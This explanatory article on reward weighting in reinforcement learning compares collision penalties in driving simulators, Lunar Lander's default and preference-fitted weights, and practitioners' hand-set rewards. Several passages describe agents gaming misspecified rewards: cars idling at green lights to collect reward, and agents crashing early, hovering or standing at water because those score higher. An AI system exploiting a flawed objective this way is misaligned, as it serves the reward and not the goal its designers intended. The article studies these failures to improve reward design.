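| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

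Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, but more runs ended off the road, so the two kinds of failure together fell by 11.5 points. Both versions had the same collision penalty, so the improvement came from penalising risk earlier. The experiment does not show whether the agents would wait behind a permanent obstacle, since neither version penalised running out of time.

Their reward also still penalises waiting slightly, because a driving-style term penalises deviations from the desired speed. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per step, so without discounting, 200 steps of waiting are penalised as much as the gentlest collision.

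Rewarding an agent while it waits can cause the opposite problem. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained an earlier driving agent called Roach, whose reward function rewards the car at each step for having the right speed. At a red light, the right speed is zero. Some of the cars learned to stay put when the light turned green, to collect more of this reward when it turned red again.

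### Why highway-env avoids negative rewards

Highway-env is a simple simulator of motorway traffic, published by the Farama Foundation. Its developers rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Rewards* explains that, with negative rewards, an agent that cannot find a good way to drive may cause a collision to end the run. Without negative rewards, ending the run early cannot increase the agent's total reward.

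The default weights in the code are 0.4 for speed, 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane and −1 for a collision. The speed feature rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30. The code then adds 1 to the weighted sum and divides the result by 1.5. In the rightmost lane, a step at 30 metres per second has a weighted sum of 0.5 and earns a reward of 1, while a step at 20 has a sum of 0.1 and earns 0.73. If the step at 30 ends in a crash, the sum is −0.5 and the reward is 0.33.

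A default run lasts 40 seconds with one decision per second, according to Farama Foundation's *Highway*, and a crash ends it early. The returns below are undiscounted.

| Run in the rightmost lane | Rescaled reward | Original weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 40 slow steps | 29.3 | 4 |
| 40 fast steps | 40 | 20 |
| Fast, crash at step 10 | 9.3 | 4 |
| Fast, crash at step 20 | 19.3 | 9 |
| Fast, crash at step 30 | 29.3 | 14 |

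With the rescaled reward, fast driving that ends in a crash at step 30 scores the same as 40 seconds of slow, safe driving, and a later crash scores higher. This assumes the car still counts as moving fast in the step where it crashes; otherwise the tie comes slightly later. Discounting moves the tie much earlier. At γ = 0.9, fast driving that crashes at step 13 already outscores the safe run.

Without rescaling, a crash at step 10 would tie with slow driving. A crash at step 20 scores above slow driving by the original sum and below it after rescaling. The order changes because a crash shortens the run, and the car loses the added constant for each missed step, although the documentation says that shifting rewards leaves the best policy unchanged.

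Even with the rescaled reward, fast driving can crash in about 52% of runs and still match the expected return of slow driving. This assumes that each fast run either crashes at step 20 or lasts the full 40 steps.

The developers say that choosing a reward that produces realistic driving is a hard problem and that their project does not address it. They want a simple reward that lets sensible behaviour, such as keeping a safe distance, emerge through learning. Researchers can change the weights, so the defaults are best seen as a starting point.

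### Collision weights in 2025 and 2026

Recent driving papers use a wide range of collision penalties, and several of these are still small relative to the other rewards. Even a penalty that looks large can be offset quickly. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 for each collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. It also adds 50 per unit of progress along the route, counting at most half a unit per step, so 20 steps of maximum progress add 500 and offset one collision.

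*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arriving, a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle, and a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Under these terminal rewards alone, a car that arrives in more than 29% of trips and hits a vehicle in the rest has a higher average return than a parked car with a return of 0.

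Sisask and colleagues give each car a reward of 0.25 per waypoint and draw its collision weight at random between 0 and 1, because they want traffic that includes both reckless and careful drivers. The collision penalty grows with speed. At 10 metres per second and the maximum weight, it is 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. A collision ends the car's run only if its collision weight is at least 0.5.

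Other designers have changed the form of the penalty. *How to Brake?* (2025) makes it grow with the square of the relative speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the penalty. The crowd reward in the older review already worked similarly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the rewards in use, a small bonus for every step without a collision, so the agent loses more reward the earlier it crashes.

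*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) goes further by replacing rewards instead of subtracting from them. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and if the car collides at any point in a stretch, the return for the whole stretch becomes −5. Progress within that stretch therefore can't offset the collision, whereas it can in a weighted sum. Rewards from earlier stretches are unaffected.

The reward in *CaRL* fails the parked-car test by a wide margin, yet it produced comparatively safe driving. *CaRL* gives the agent one point for each percent of the route it completes. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point, so a crash halfway returns 49, while a parked car returns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the penalty small so that an agent early in training does not score worse by driving than by staying parked.

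On a CARLA benchmark, the agent trained with the simpler reward collided with other vehicles at a rate of 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach. It had also trained on 30 times as much data, so the difference cannot be attributed to the reward alone. With equal data, the simpler reward scored worse than Roach's when each update used a small batch of experience, and much better when each update used a large one.

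The small penalty does less harm in *CaRL* because the agent gains little by risking a crash. Apart from the effect of discounting, the reward for completing a route is the same whether the trip is fast or slow, so a car that can finish safely has little reason to take risks. In highway-env, speed earns points, so the agent can earn more by driving less safely. The parked-car test still matters for *CaRL* when the agent cannot finish safely, because driving until it crashes then earns more than staying put.

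Low crash rates in simulation are also limited evidence that a reward penalizes collisions correctly. Sisask and colleagues cite Gigaflow, a system trained by simulating cars driving among copies of themselves, which went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained cars the same way, some with a simple reward and some with a more complex one. Cars trained with either reward rarely caused collisions among their own copies, but they did less well among cars that followed a different driving model. The paper credits Gigaflow's practice of varying the reward weights during training with narrowing that gap.

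## Lunar Lander's default weights beside weights learned from preferences

Knox and colleagues had to judge driving rewards by assuming which outcomes people would prefer. Muslimani and colleagues recorded one person's choices for a simulated spacecraft, fitted reward weights to them, and published the fitted weights beside the defaults. The fitted rewards match that person's choices more often than the default reward does, but agents trained on them land less reliably than agents trained on the default.

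### The task and its eight features

Lunar Lander is a two-dimensional simulation that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad between two flags, using a main engine and two side engines. A run ends when the craft's body touches the ground, when it flies off the side of the screen or comes to rest, or after 1,000 frames (20 seconds). Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the task's official documentation, counts a run as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

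The reward is a weighted sum of eight features:

| Feature | What it measures in each frame | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Change in distance to the pad | −100 |
| Speed | Change in speed | −100 |
| Tilt | Change in the angle from upright | −100 |
| Leg contact | Change in the number of legs on the ground | 10 |
| Side engine | Whether a side engine is firing | −0.03 |
| Main engine | Whether the main engine is firing | −0.3 |
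| Crash | Whether the craft crashes | −100 |
| Safe landing | Whether the craft comes to rest safely | 100 |

A negative weight on distance rewards the craft for approaching the pad, because the change in distance is then negative. One unit of distance is half the screen's width horizontally, or half its height vertically. The craft starts about 1.41 units above the pad.

A safe landing earns the same 100 points whether it is on or off the pad. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) point out that human players naturally aim between the flags, so they added a penalty for landing off the pad. It rises from 25 points just outside the pad to 100 at the edge of the screen.

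### Four features that mostly cancel

The first four features measure changes, so their totals depend only on the lander's state at the start and end of a run, as with potential-based shaping. Drifting away from the pad and coming back cancel out, as do speeding up and braking, or tilting and straightening up.

The source code, *lunar_lander.py*, calculates this part of the reward from a single number for each state,

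$$\Phi(s) = -100\,(\text{distance} + \text{speed} + \text{tilt}) + 10 \times \text{legs on the ground}$$

and pays the difference between the new value and the previous one. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the task that reports several rewards separately, labels this part "shaping reward".

Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping formula multiplies the new potential by the discount factor γ, but Lunar Lander's code does not. At γ = 0.99, this omission works like an extra penalty of 1 point for every frame the craft spends one unit from the pad, so it encourages the agent to come down soon.

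The code also does not set the potential to zero at the end of a run, so the final position still affects the total reward. On level ground, landing half a unit to the side of the pad's centre earns 50 points less than landing at the centre. Nothing else in the default reward encourages an agent to aim for the pad.

### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward ranks the same pairs by their returns. TAC is then Kendall's tau-b, an older statistic for comparing two rankings:

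$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ the number tied only according to the person.

Suppose a person compares five pairs of landings and the reward agrees on four. Then TAC is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If the reward agrees on three, disagrees on one and gives equal returns to the fifth, TAC is

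$$\frac{3 - 1}{\sqrt{5 \times 4}} = 0.45$$

Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, so a score of 0 means agreement on half the pairs, the rate expected from guessing.

The score counts every pair equally, so ranking a crash above a safe landing lowers it by as much as misjudging which of two good landings was slightly better. The score also depends on which runs people compare, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

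### Turning the score into a loss

TAC cannot guide gradient descent directly. A small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays the same and gives no direction for improvement. In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count of agreements with a smooth curve and called the result Soft-TAC:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } \; y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(A) - G(B))\big)$$

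Here $y$ is 1 if the person prefers A and −1 if the person prefers B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The loss is 1 minus Soft-TAC. As α grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement, and the average approaches TAC.

In the example with four agreements, suppose the person's choices have higher returns by 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 points in those four pairs, and a lower return by 1 point in the fifth. With α = 1, the contributions are 0.96, 0.96, 0.46, 0.10 and −0.76, so Soft-TAC is 0.35. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises it to 0.55, close to the TAC of 0.6.

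The same change makes the cross-entropy loss worse. Its average over the five pairs rises from 0.54 to 2.06, because the loss on the one misranked pair grows from 1.3 to 10. Soft-TAC therefore rewards larger weights where cross-entropy penalises them, which probably explains why the Soft-TAC weights for Lunar Lander are mostly the larger ones.

The two losses also respond differently to answers that strongly contradict the reward. When a reward misranks a pair by 5 points, the cross-entropy gradient is still 99% of its maximum, while the Soft-TAC gradient is about 0.02% of its maximum. Muslimani and colleagues demonstrate the effect by fitting a single weight to five comparisons, one of them mislabelled. With Soft-TAC, the weight climbed steadily to about 2.3. With cross-entropy, it barely rose because the mislabelled answer kept undoing progress on the others.

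This helps when the surprising answer is a mistake. When the person meant it, the fit may ignore a real preference.

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, when answers are error-free and α is very large, the rewards with the lowest Soft-TAC loss are exactly those that rank every pair as the person did, if any such reward exists. These rewards count as equally good, even if they disagree about runs that nobody compared. A second theorem shows that wrong answers do not change which reward is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

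### The fitted weights

One of the paper's authors acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, without seeing any rewards or other numbers. The stated goal was to land accurately. The expert preferred the more efficient of two successful landings, such as the faster one. When both landings failed, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before crashing, because it saved fuel.

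Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight weights to these answers ten times with each loss. They started each fit from different random weights and fixed α at 1. The table shows the default weights, the Soft-TAC fit with the highest TAC, and the range across the ten fits for each loss.

| Feature | Default | Best Soft-TAC fit | All Soft-TAC fits | All cross-entropy fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −100 | −6.34 | −11.22 to −3.60 | −5.12 to −1.84 |
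| Speed | −100 | 0.16 | −3.74 to 0.84 | −2.02 to −0.03 |
| Tilt | −100 | −18.02 | −18.02 to 0.08 | −4.05 to −0.65 |
| Leg contact | 10 | 4.81 | −0.72 to 4.81 | 0.79 to 3.25 |
| Side engine | −0.03 | −0.26 | −0.29 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.00 |
| Main engine | −0.3 | 0.18 | −0.26 to 0.18 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
| Crash | −100 | −32.92 | −32.92 to −8.09 | −14.97 to −3.94 |
| Safe landing | 100 | 99.29 | 8.09 to 99.29 | 4.25 to 32.03 |
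| TAC | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

If there were no ties, a TAC of 0.62 means the default reward ranked 120 of the 148 pairs as the expert did and the other 28 the opposite way. The best fit got 9 pairs wrong, and the worst got 15 wrong.

The comparison somewhat favours the learned weights, because they were fitted to the expert's answers and the default weights were not. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of test pairs. Eight weights are too few to encode 148 answers individually, though, so the gap probably reflects a real difference between the default and this expert's preferences, which another expert might not share.

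The trade-off ratios follow from the published weights by division:

| Ratio | Default | Soft-TAC fits (median) | Cross-entropy fits (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash to distance | 1 | 2.2 to 5.5 (2.6) | 1.7 to 5.3 (2.9) |
| Safe landing to distance | 1 | 2.1 to 15.7 (3.8) | 2.1 to 12.5 (4.3) |
| Speed to distance | 1 | −0.18 to 0.53 (0.29) | 0.01 to 0.63 (0.32) |

The first two rows compare sizes and ignore signs. A negative ratio for speed means that the fit rewards the craft for speeding up.

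All twenty fits give crashes and safe landings more weight relative to distance than the default does, and speed less. Under the default, flying the 1.41 units from the starting height down to the pad earns 141 points, more than the 100 points a crash subtracts. In every fit, a crash subtracts more than the approach earns, because the ratio of crash weight to distance weight is at least 1.7.

The exact ratios are much less certain than their direction. The same 148 answers produced safe-landing ratios from 2.1 to 15.7. They set a minimum for the ratio but barely limit how high it can go, probably because a bonus that already ranks every landing above every crash can grow without reordering those pairs.

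The engine weights are even harder to interpret. Three of the Soft-TAC fits reward use of the main engine, and three others reward use of the side engines. But in all twenty fits the two weights sum to a negative number, so firing both kinds of engine in the same frame always lowers the reward. If the engines usually fired together in the clips, the expert's answers could show a dislike of engine use without showing how to divide the penalty between the two kinds.

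### Three runs under two rewards

The best Soft-TAC fit is one of those that reward firing the main engine. To see what difference this makes, we can use the published weights and the physics in the code to calculate returns for three simple runs. The paper does not report these returns.

In all three runs the craft starts at rest, upright and directly above the pad. It never uses its side engines, and rewards are not discounted. The brief leg contact in a crash is left out.

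- In the gentle landing, the main engine fires for 100 frames. A comment in the code puts the fuel cost of a typical landing at about 30 points, which is the same amount.
- In the quick crash, the craft falls freely for 68 frames and hits the ground at a speed of 1.83 units.
- In the long hover, the craft stays at its starting height for about ten and a half seconds and then falls in the same way. Hovering takes about 300 frames of main-engine use, because the engine has to fire 57% of the time to hold the craft up.

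| Run and reward | Distance | Speed | Legs | Main engine | Ending | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle landing, default | 141 | 0 | 20 | −30 | 100 | 231 |
| Quick crash, default | 141 | −183 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −142 |
| Long hover, default | 141 | −183 | 0 | −90 | −100 | −232 |
| Gentle landing, best fit | 9 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 99 | 136 |
| Quick crash, best fit | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −33 | −24 |
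| Long hover, best fit | 9 | 0 | 0 | 54 | −33 | 30 |

The default return for the landing looks realistic. It is above the 200 points that count as a solution. The 141 points for the descent are also close to the range in Gym's *Lunar Lander*, an older version of the documentation, which gives 100 to 140 points for reaching the pad and coming to rest.

The default reward and the fitted reward with the highest TAC both rank the landing first. The default ranks the quick crash above the long hover, as the expert did, but the fitted reward ranks the hover above the crash because it gives 0.18 points for each frame of main-engine use. It would also give a landing after the same long hover a return of 190, ranking it above the direct landing.

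Real hovering also uses the side engines, and each frame of side-engine use subtracts 0.26 points in this fit. If the side engines fire for at least 0.7 frames per frame of main-engine use, hovering no longer gains points. The fit may therefore have ranked the expert's actual clips correctly even though it misranks this simplified run.

Discounting also changes how the default weights rank trajectories. The agents in the experiment trained with γ = 0.99. With that discount factor, the quick crash returns about −90 under the default weights and the long hover about −18, because the crash after the hover comes too late to matter much. TAC scores a reward together with its discount factor, so the same weights can match a person's preferences at one discount factor and conflict with them at another.

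The positive engine weight does not necessarily make an agent hover forever. At γ = 0.99, endless hovering is worth about 10 points under the best fit, while the landing bonus alone is worth about 17 when discounted to the start of a gentle 3.5-second landing. The fit misranks some runs, but it still rewards landing more than hovering.

### Better agreement, worse landings

Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and measured how often the craft landed with at least one leg on the pad. For each fitted reward, they tested five versions of the agent saved near the end of training, with five runs each.

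| Reward | TAC | Landed on the pad | Landed safely elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.62 | 100% | – |
| Soft-TAC fits | 0.81 to 0.88 | 70% | 14% |
| Cross-entropy fits | 0.80 to 0.85 | 50% | 0% |

The difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance. The standard errors are 12 percentage points for Soft-TAC and 17 for cross-entropy, and the adjusted p-value is 0.29.

The ten success rates in the cross-entropy result average 50%, with a standard error of 16.7 points. That is the largest standard error possible for ten rates with this average, and it occurs only when five are 0% and five are 100%. So five of the rewards must have trained agents that landed on the pad practically every time, and the other five agents that practically never did. All ten rewards have a TAC between 0.80 and 0.85, and such similar scores could hardly have been used to predict which rewards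 would work. In the same paper's study of practitioners, a hand-set reward with a TAC of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad.

### How a reward can misrank runs and still train well

Training searches for the best policy, while TAC compares many pairs of runs, most of which may not include a good landing. A reward can rank two crashes in the wrong order without giving an agent that can land a reason to choose either. In the three runs above, the default weights at γ = 0.99 rank the long hover above the quick crash, against the expert's preference, but a trained agent does neither.

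The default can also misrank runs because of the random push at the start, which the agent doesn't control. The push can give the craft nearly one unit of speed. A craft that starts fast and ends at rest earns nearly 100 points for slowing down, while one that starts slowly earns almost none. By comparison, using the main engine for 50 fewer frames saves only 15 points. When two clips both show good landings, the default's ranking may therefore depend more on the push than on the flying, though an expert watching them would have little reason to care about the push.

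Muslimani and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve a reward's ranking of two runs only if they start from the same distribution of states. If one run starts with a hard push and the other with a gentle one, the shaping can reverse their ranking.

When the starting conditions do match, the theorem shows that adding potential-based shaping leaves TAC unchanged, however much the shaping helps or hinders learning. This is useful for judging which goal a reward specifies, since shaping that helps learning should not count as a change of goal. It also means that TAC cannot measure how easy a reward is to learn from.

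The fitted rewards seem to have lost much of this guidance. The preferences concern whole runs, over which the penalties for speeding up and the rewards for braking cancel. Every safe landing ends at rest, so the final speed can only distinguish one failure from another. The preferences therefore provide little evidence for a large weight on speed. But an agent learns from the reward in each frame, where the speed feature penalizes speeding up before the lander hits the ground.

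In free fall, the default reward is negative from the first frame. The craft loses 2.7 points per frame for gaining speed, and the reward for getting closer does not make up for this until frame 45. Under the best Soft-TAC fit, every frame of the same fall earns a small positive reward until the crash, so an untrained agent has to learn from the crash that it should have braked a second earlier.

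The fits also give an agent less reason to aim for the pad. Landing half a unit to the side loses an agent 50 of 231 points under the default weights, but only 3 of 136 under the best fit. This may explain why 14% of the runs with Soft-TAC rewards ended with a safe landing off the pad. It can't be the whole explanation, because the cross-entropy fits have similar ratios and their agents never landed safely off the pad.

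The expert did care about landing on the pad, so the small weight on distance needs another explanation. If nearly all the safe landings in the clips were on the pad, the fit could attribute the expert's preference for them to the safe-landing feature and leave little weight for distance. More comparisons between landings on and off the pad would settle this.

Success with the default reward also depends on the learning algorithm. Yang (2026), in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, trained three algorithms on the default reward in the windless version of the task with four discrete actions. An episode counted as a success if the craft came to rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) succeeded in 98.8% of episodes, a deep Q-network in 57.2%, and a version of SAC for discrete actions in none. A low success rate therefore does not show that a reward, whether default or fitted,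 is misspecified.

The default weights need the same caution, because the distance weight serves two purposes. It sets how much distance matters relative to a crash, and it guides an agent that does not yet know how to fly. It guides the agent well, but equating a crash with one unit of distance seems a poor measure of how bad a crash is, and the expert's answers contradict it. A designer could separate the two purposes by keeping the fitted weights and adding a strong potential-based bonus for being close, slow and upright. By Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, the bonus would not change which policies are best under the fitted reward, and it would give the agent a signal in every frame. Muslimani and colleagues did not test this combination.

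## What practitioners get wrong when they set weights by hand

Designers mostly set reward weights by trial and error. They choose weights, train an agent, watch what it does and change the weights. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox et al., 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward this way.

A designer who adjusts weights until the agent behaves as desired may only be compensating for a quirk of the learning algorithm, so Knox and colleagues list this practice as a warning sign. They advise designers to use the agent's observed behavior only to improve how the reward measures outcomes or to tune a shaping reward kept separate from the true one.

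### Four weights for food and water

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates, all of whom had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the ten whose agents performed best earned a $10 bonus.

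The agent moves around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, but the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and only drinking relieves thirst. The goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible.

The reward has one weight for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task's own reward beside those of two participants, P23 and P25.

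| State | Task's own reward | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the available algorithms could learn from the task's own reward, but 97% of the participants still added shaping. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 had the correct optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore submitted a reward that misspecified the task.

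P23 and P25 both made the mistake of rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent can stay in that state by standing at the water and drinking.

The distance to the food determines whether fetching it scores better than standing at the water. On the smaller of the two grids that participants used, the walk takes three steps at best and nine at worst. An agent that has just drunk reaches the food before it gets thirsty 73% of the time over three steps, but only 39% over nine. Suppose it walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and comes back, turning round early if it gets thirsty on the way. Under P23's weights, it averages roughly 0.62 points per step over the short distance and 0.39 over the long one. Standing at the water earns 0.5 per step if constant drinking prevents thirst, so P23's reward works in the three-step layout but fails in the nine-step one. Under P25's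 weights, the long trip averages slightly less than zero, while standing still earns 0.3.

Booth and colleagues trace most of these failures to how people chose the weights. In their sessions, 83% of participants rated how good it is to be in each state and used the ratings as weights. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them, P23, warned that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still submitted a reward that gives 0.5 for doing so.

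P25's weights are defensible as a rating of states, because being only hungry is better than being both hungry and thirsty. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a small reward it can collect 200 times outweighs a larger one it can collect only occasionally. The bicycle-riding agent that circled its starting point exploited the same kind of error.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

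A reward can specify the task correctly and still work with only some learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it does well with the algorithm and settings its designer used, but another reward would do better across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

They tested this by training agents on 5,196 sets of the four weights, ten times each, with Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The rankings barely agreed, with Kendall's tau-b, the statistic behind TAC, between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

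One reward gave 0.1 for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about 47 of the 200 steps fed, averaged over 1,000 new training runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, they spent about 6 steps fed.

Some of the disagreement between rankings could be noise, since each reward had only ten runs. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so a reward may do badly at the new value even if the agent learns correctly. Neither point applies to the learning rate, where large differences also appeared in a retest with 1,000 runs per reward.

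Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms, each on the same 107 of the participants' own rewards, and compared the resulting rankings of the rewards. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C). For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task's own reward, with no shaping.

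Participants often discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a generous definition of overfitting, because it counts participants even if their final reward did better with the other two algorithms. The share is 46% when rewards are compared by their average performance across all three.

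P20 shows how this can happen. An early reward of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 (in the order of the table) kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode with a double deep Q-network. P20 then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which kept them fed for 0.2 steps with the same algorithm. The two rewards have fairly similar trade-offs, but the numbers in the later one are about a hundred times larger, which probably disrupted the neural network's training, as such large numbers can.

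Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define two rewards, one that states the problem and one that is used for training and treated as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the training reward freely and still judge every agent by the first reward.

### Choosing between rewards with a score

Training an agent to check each new set of weights is slow, and the result depends on the learner as well as the reward. TAC avoids both problems because it scores a reward on recorded runs. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps practitioners choose between rewards that someone else wrote.

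Eleven practitioners were asked to choose between two Hungry-Thirsty rewards at a time. Each did four rounds with only the weights, four with the TAC of each reward, and four with TAC and a plot of how each reward ranked the runs. In every round they could also consult an imaginary expert's ranking of 12 runs, based on the number of steps the agent spent fed, with videos of the runs. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other.

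| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Weights and TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Weights, TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Without the score, more than half of the participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, though three chose correctly every time. The differences in accuracy and workload are statistically significant, but the differences in time are not, and the times don't include the work of ranking the 12 runs beforehand.

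The published list of reward pairs suggests that the choices were easier than they looked. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward has a positive weight for being hungry but not thirsty, the better one does not, and agents trained on the worse one stayed fed for fewer than two steps per episode on average. Anyone who knew to look for that mistake could have answered those 11 correctly without a score. Most of the participants evidently did not know, but TAC still led them to the right answer. The experiment is weaker evidence about rewards that differ in subtler ways.

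### Setting eight weights for Lunar Lander

In a 2026 experiment, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward to match an expert's preferences. The participants watched 15 of the expert's 148 pairs of clips and could change the weights as often as they liked. After each change, they all saw the return of both runs in each pair, and six of the 11 also saw the reward's TAC.

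Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each final reward with SAC and measured how often the agents landed on the pad. On average, agents landed there 63% of the time when participants had seen the score and 20% when they had not. Participants who saw the score also reported a lower workload, 2.81 compared with 4.07. They still needed many attempts, changing the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

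The participants without the score could have worked it out by counting how many pairs their reward ranked correctly. TAC added a single number that went up or down with every change.

The table lists all 11 final rewards in order of TAC, with the participants renumbered to match. Negative weights on distance and speed reward the agent for approaching the pad and slowing down.

| Designer | Saw TAC | Distance | Speed | Tilt | Legs | Side engine | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | TAC | Landed on pad |
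|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −55.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 2 | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 4 | No | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −2 | 100 | 0.61 | 0% |
| 5 | Yes | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.62 | 100% |
| 6 | No | −2,000 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 99% |
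| 7 | No | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0% |
| 8 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 17% |
| 9 | Yes | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −5 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 60% |
| 10 | Yes | −10 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −25 | 78 | 0.76 | 100% |
| 11 | Yes | −100 | −5 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 99% |

After 79 rounds of changes, Designer 1's reward function gave 20 points for crashing. That is the most obvious error in the table, but the engine weights probably did more harm. Each frame with a side engine firing earns 5 points, so a craft that stays in the air firing its side engines for all 1,000 frames earns 5,000 points, while landing safely earns 100. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, firing them forever is worth about 500. As in Hungry-Thirsty, the designer gave a small reward for something the agent can do at every step.

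Designers 2 and 3 rewarded the craft for moving away from the pad and for speeding up. With the simulator's physics and a discount factor of 0.99, climbing at full thrust is worth roughly 12 points under designer 2's weights and 16 under designer 3's, while a gentle landing is worth less than 5 under either. Muslimani and colleagues describe the distance feature as "progress toward the landing pad", which may have contributed to the mistake because it suggests a positive weight. The feature measures the change in distance, so it needs a negative weight. Designer 3 stopped after 16 rounds despite seeing a TAC of 0.42.

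### Sensible weights that never produced a landing

No agent trained on designer 7's reward function ever landed on the pad, although every weight either has a sensible sign or is zero. It rewards approaching the pad, staying upright, touching down and saving fuel, and penalises crashing as much as it rewards landing.

Designer 5's reward is almost the same as designer 7's, and designer 5's agents landed on the pad every time. The two rewards have identical weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing. They differ a little on speed and more on tilt, and only designer 7's penalizes engine use, by 0.1 per frame.

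The fuel penalty is the most likely cause of the difference, though nobody has tested the weights one at a time. A gentle landing takes about 100 frames of the main engine, so under designer 7's weights the fuel penalty cancels the whole 10-point bonus for landing. A landing still returns about 3 points and a quick crash about −9, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But an untrained agent that brakes for 50 frames and still crashes loses 5 points more than if it had just fallen. Nothing in the reward encourages slowing down for its own sake, so the agent can easily learn, before it has ever landed, to leave the engine off.

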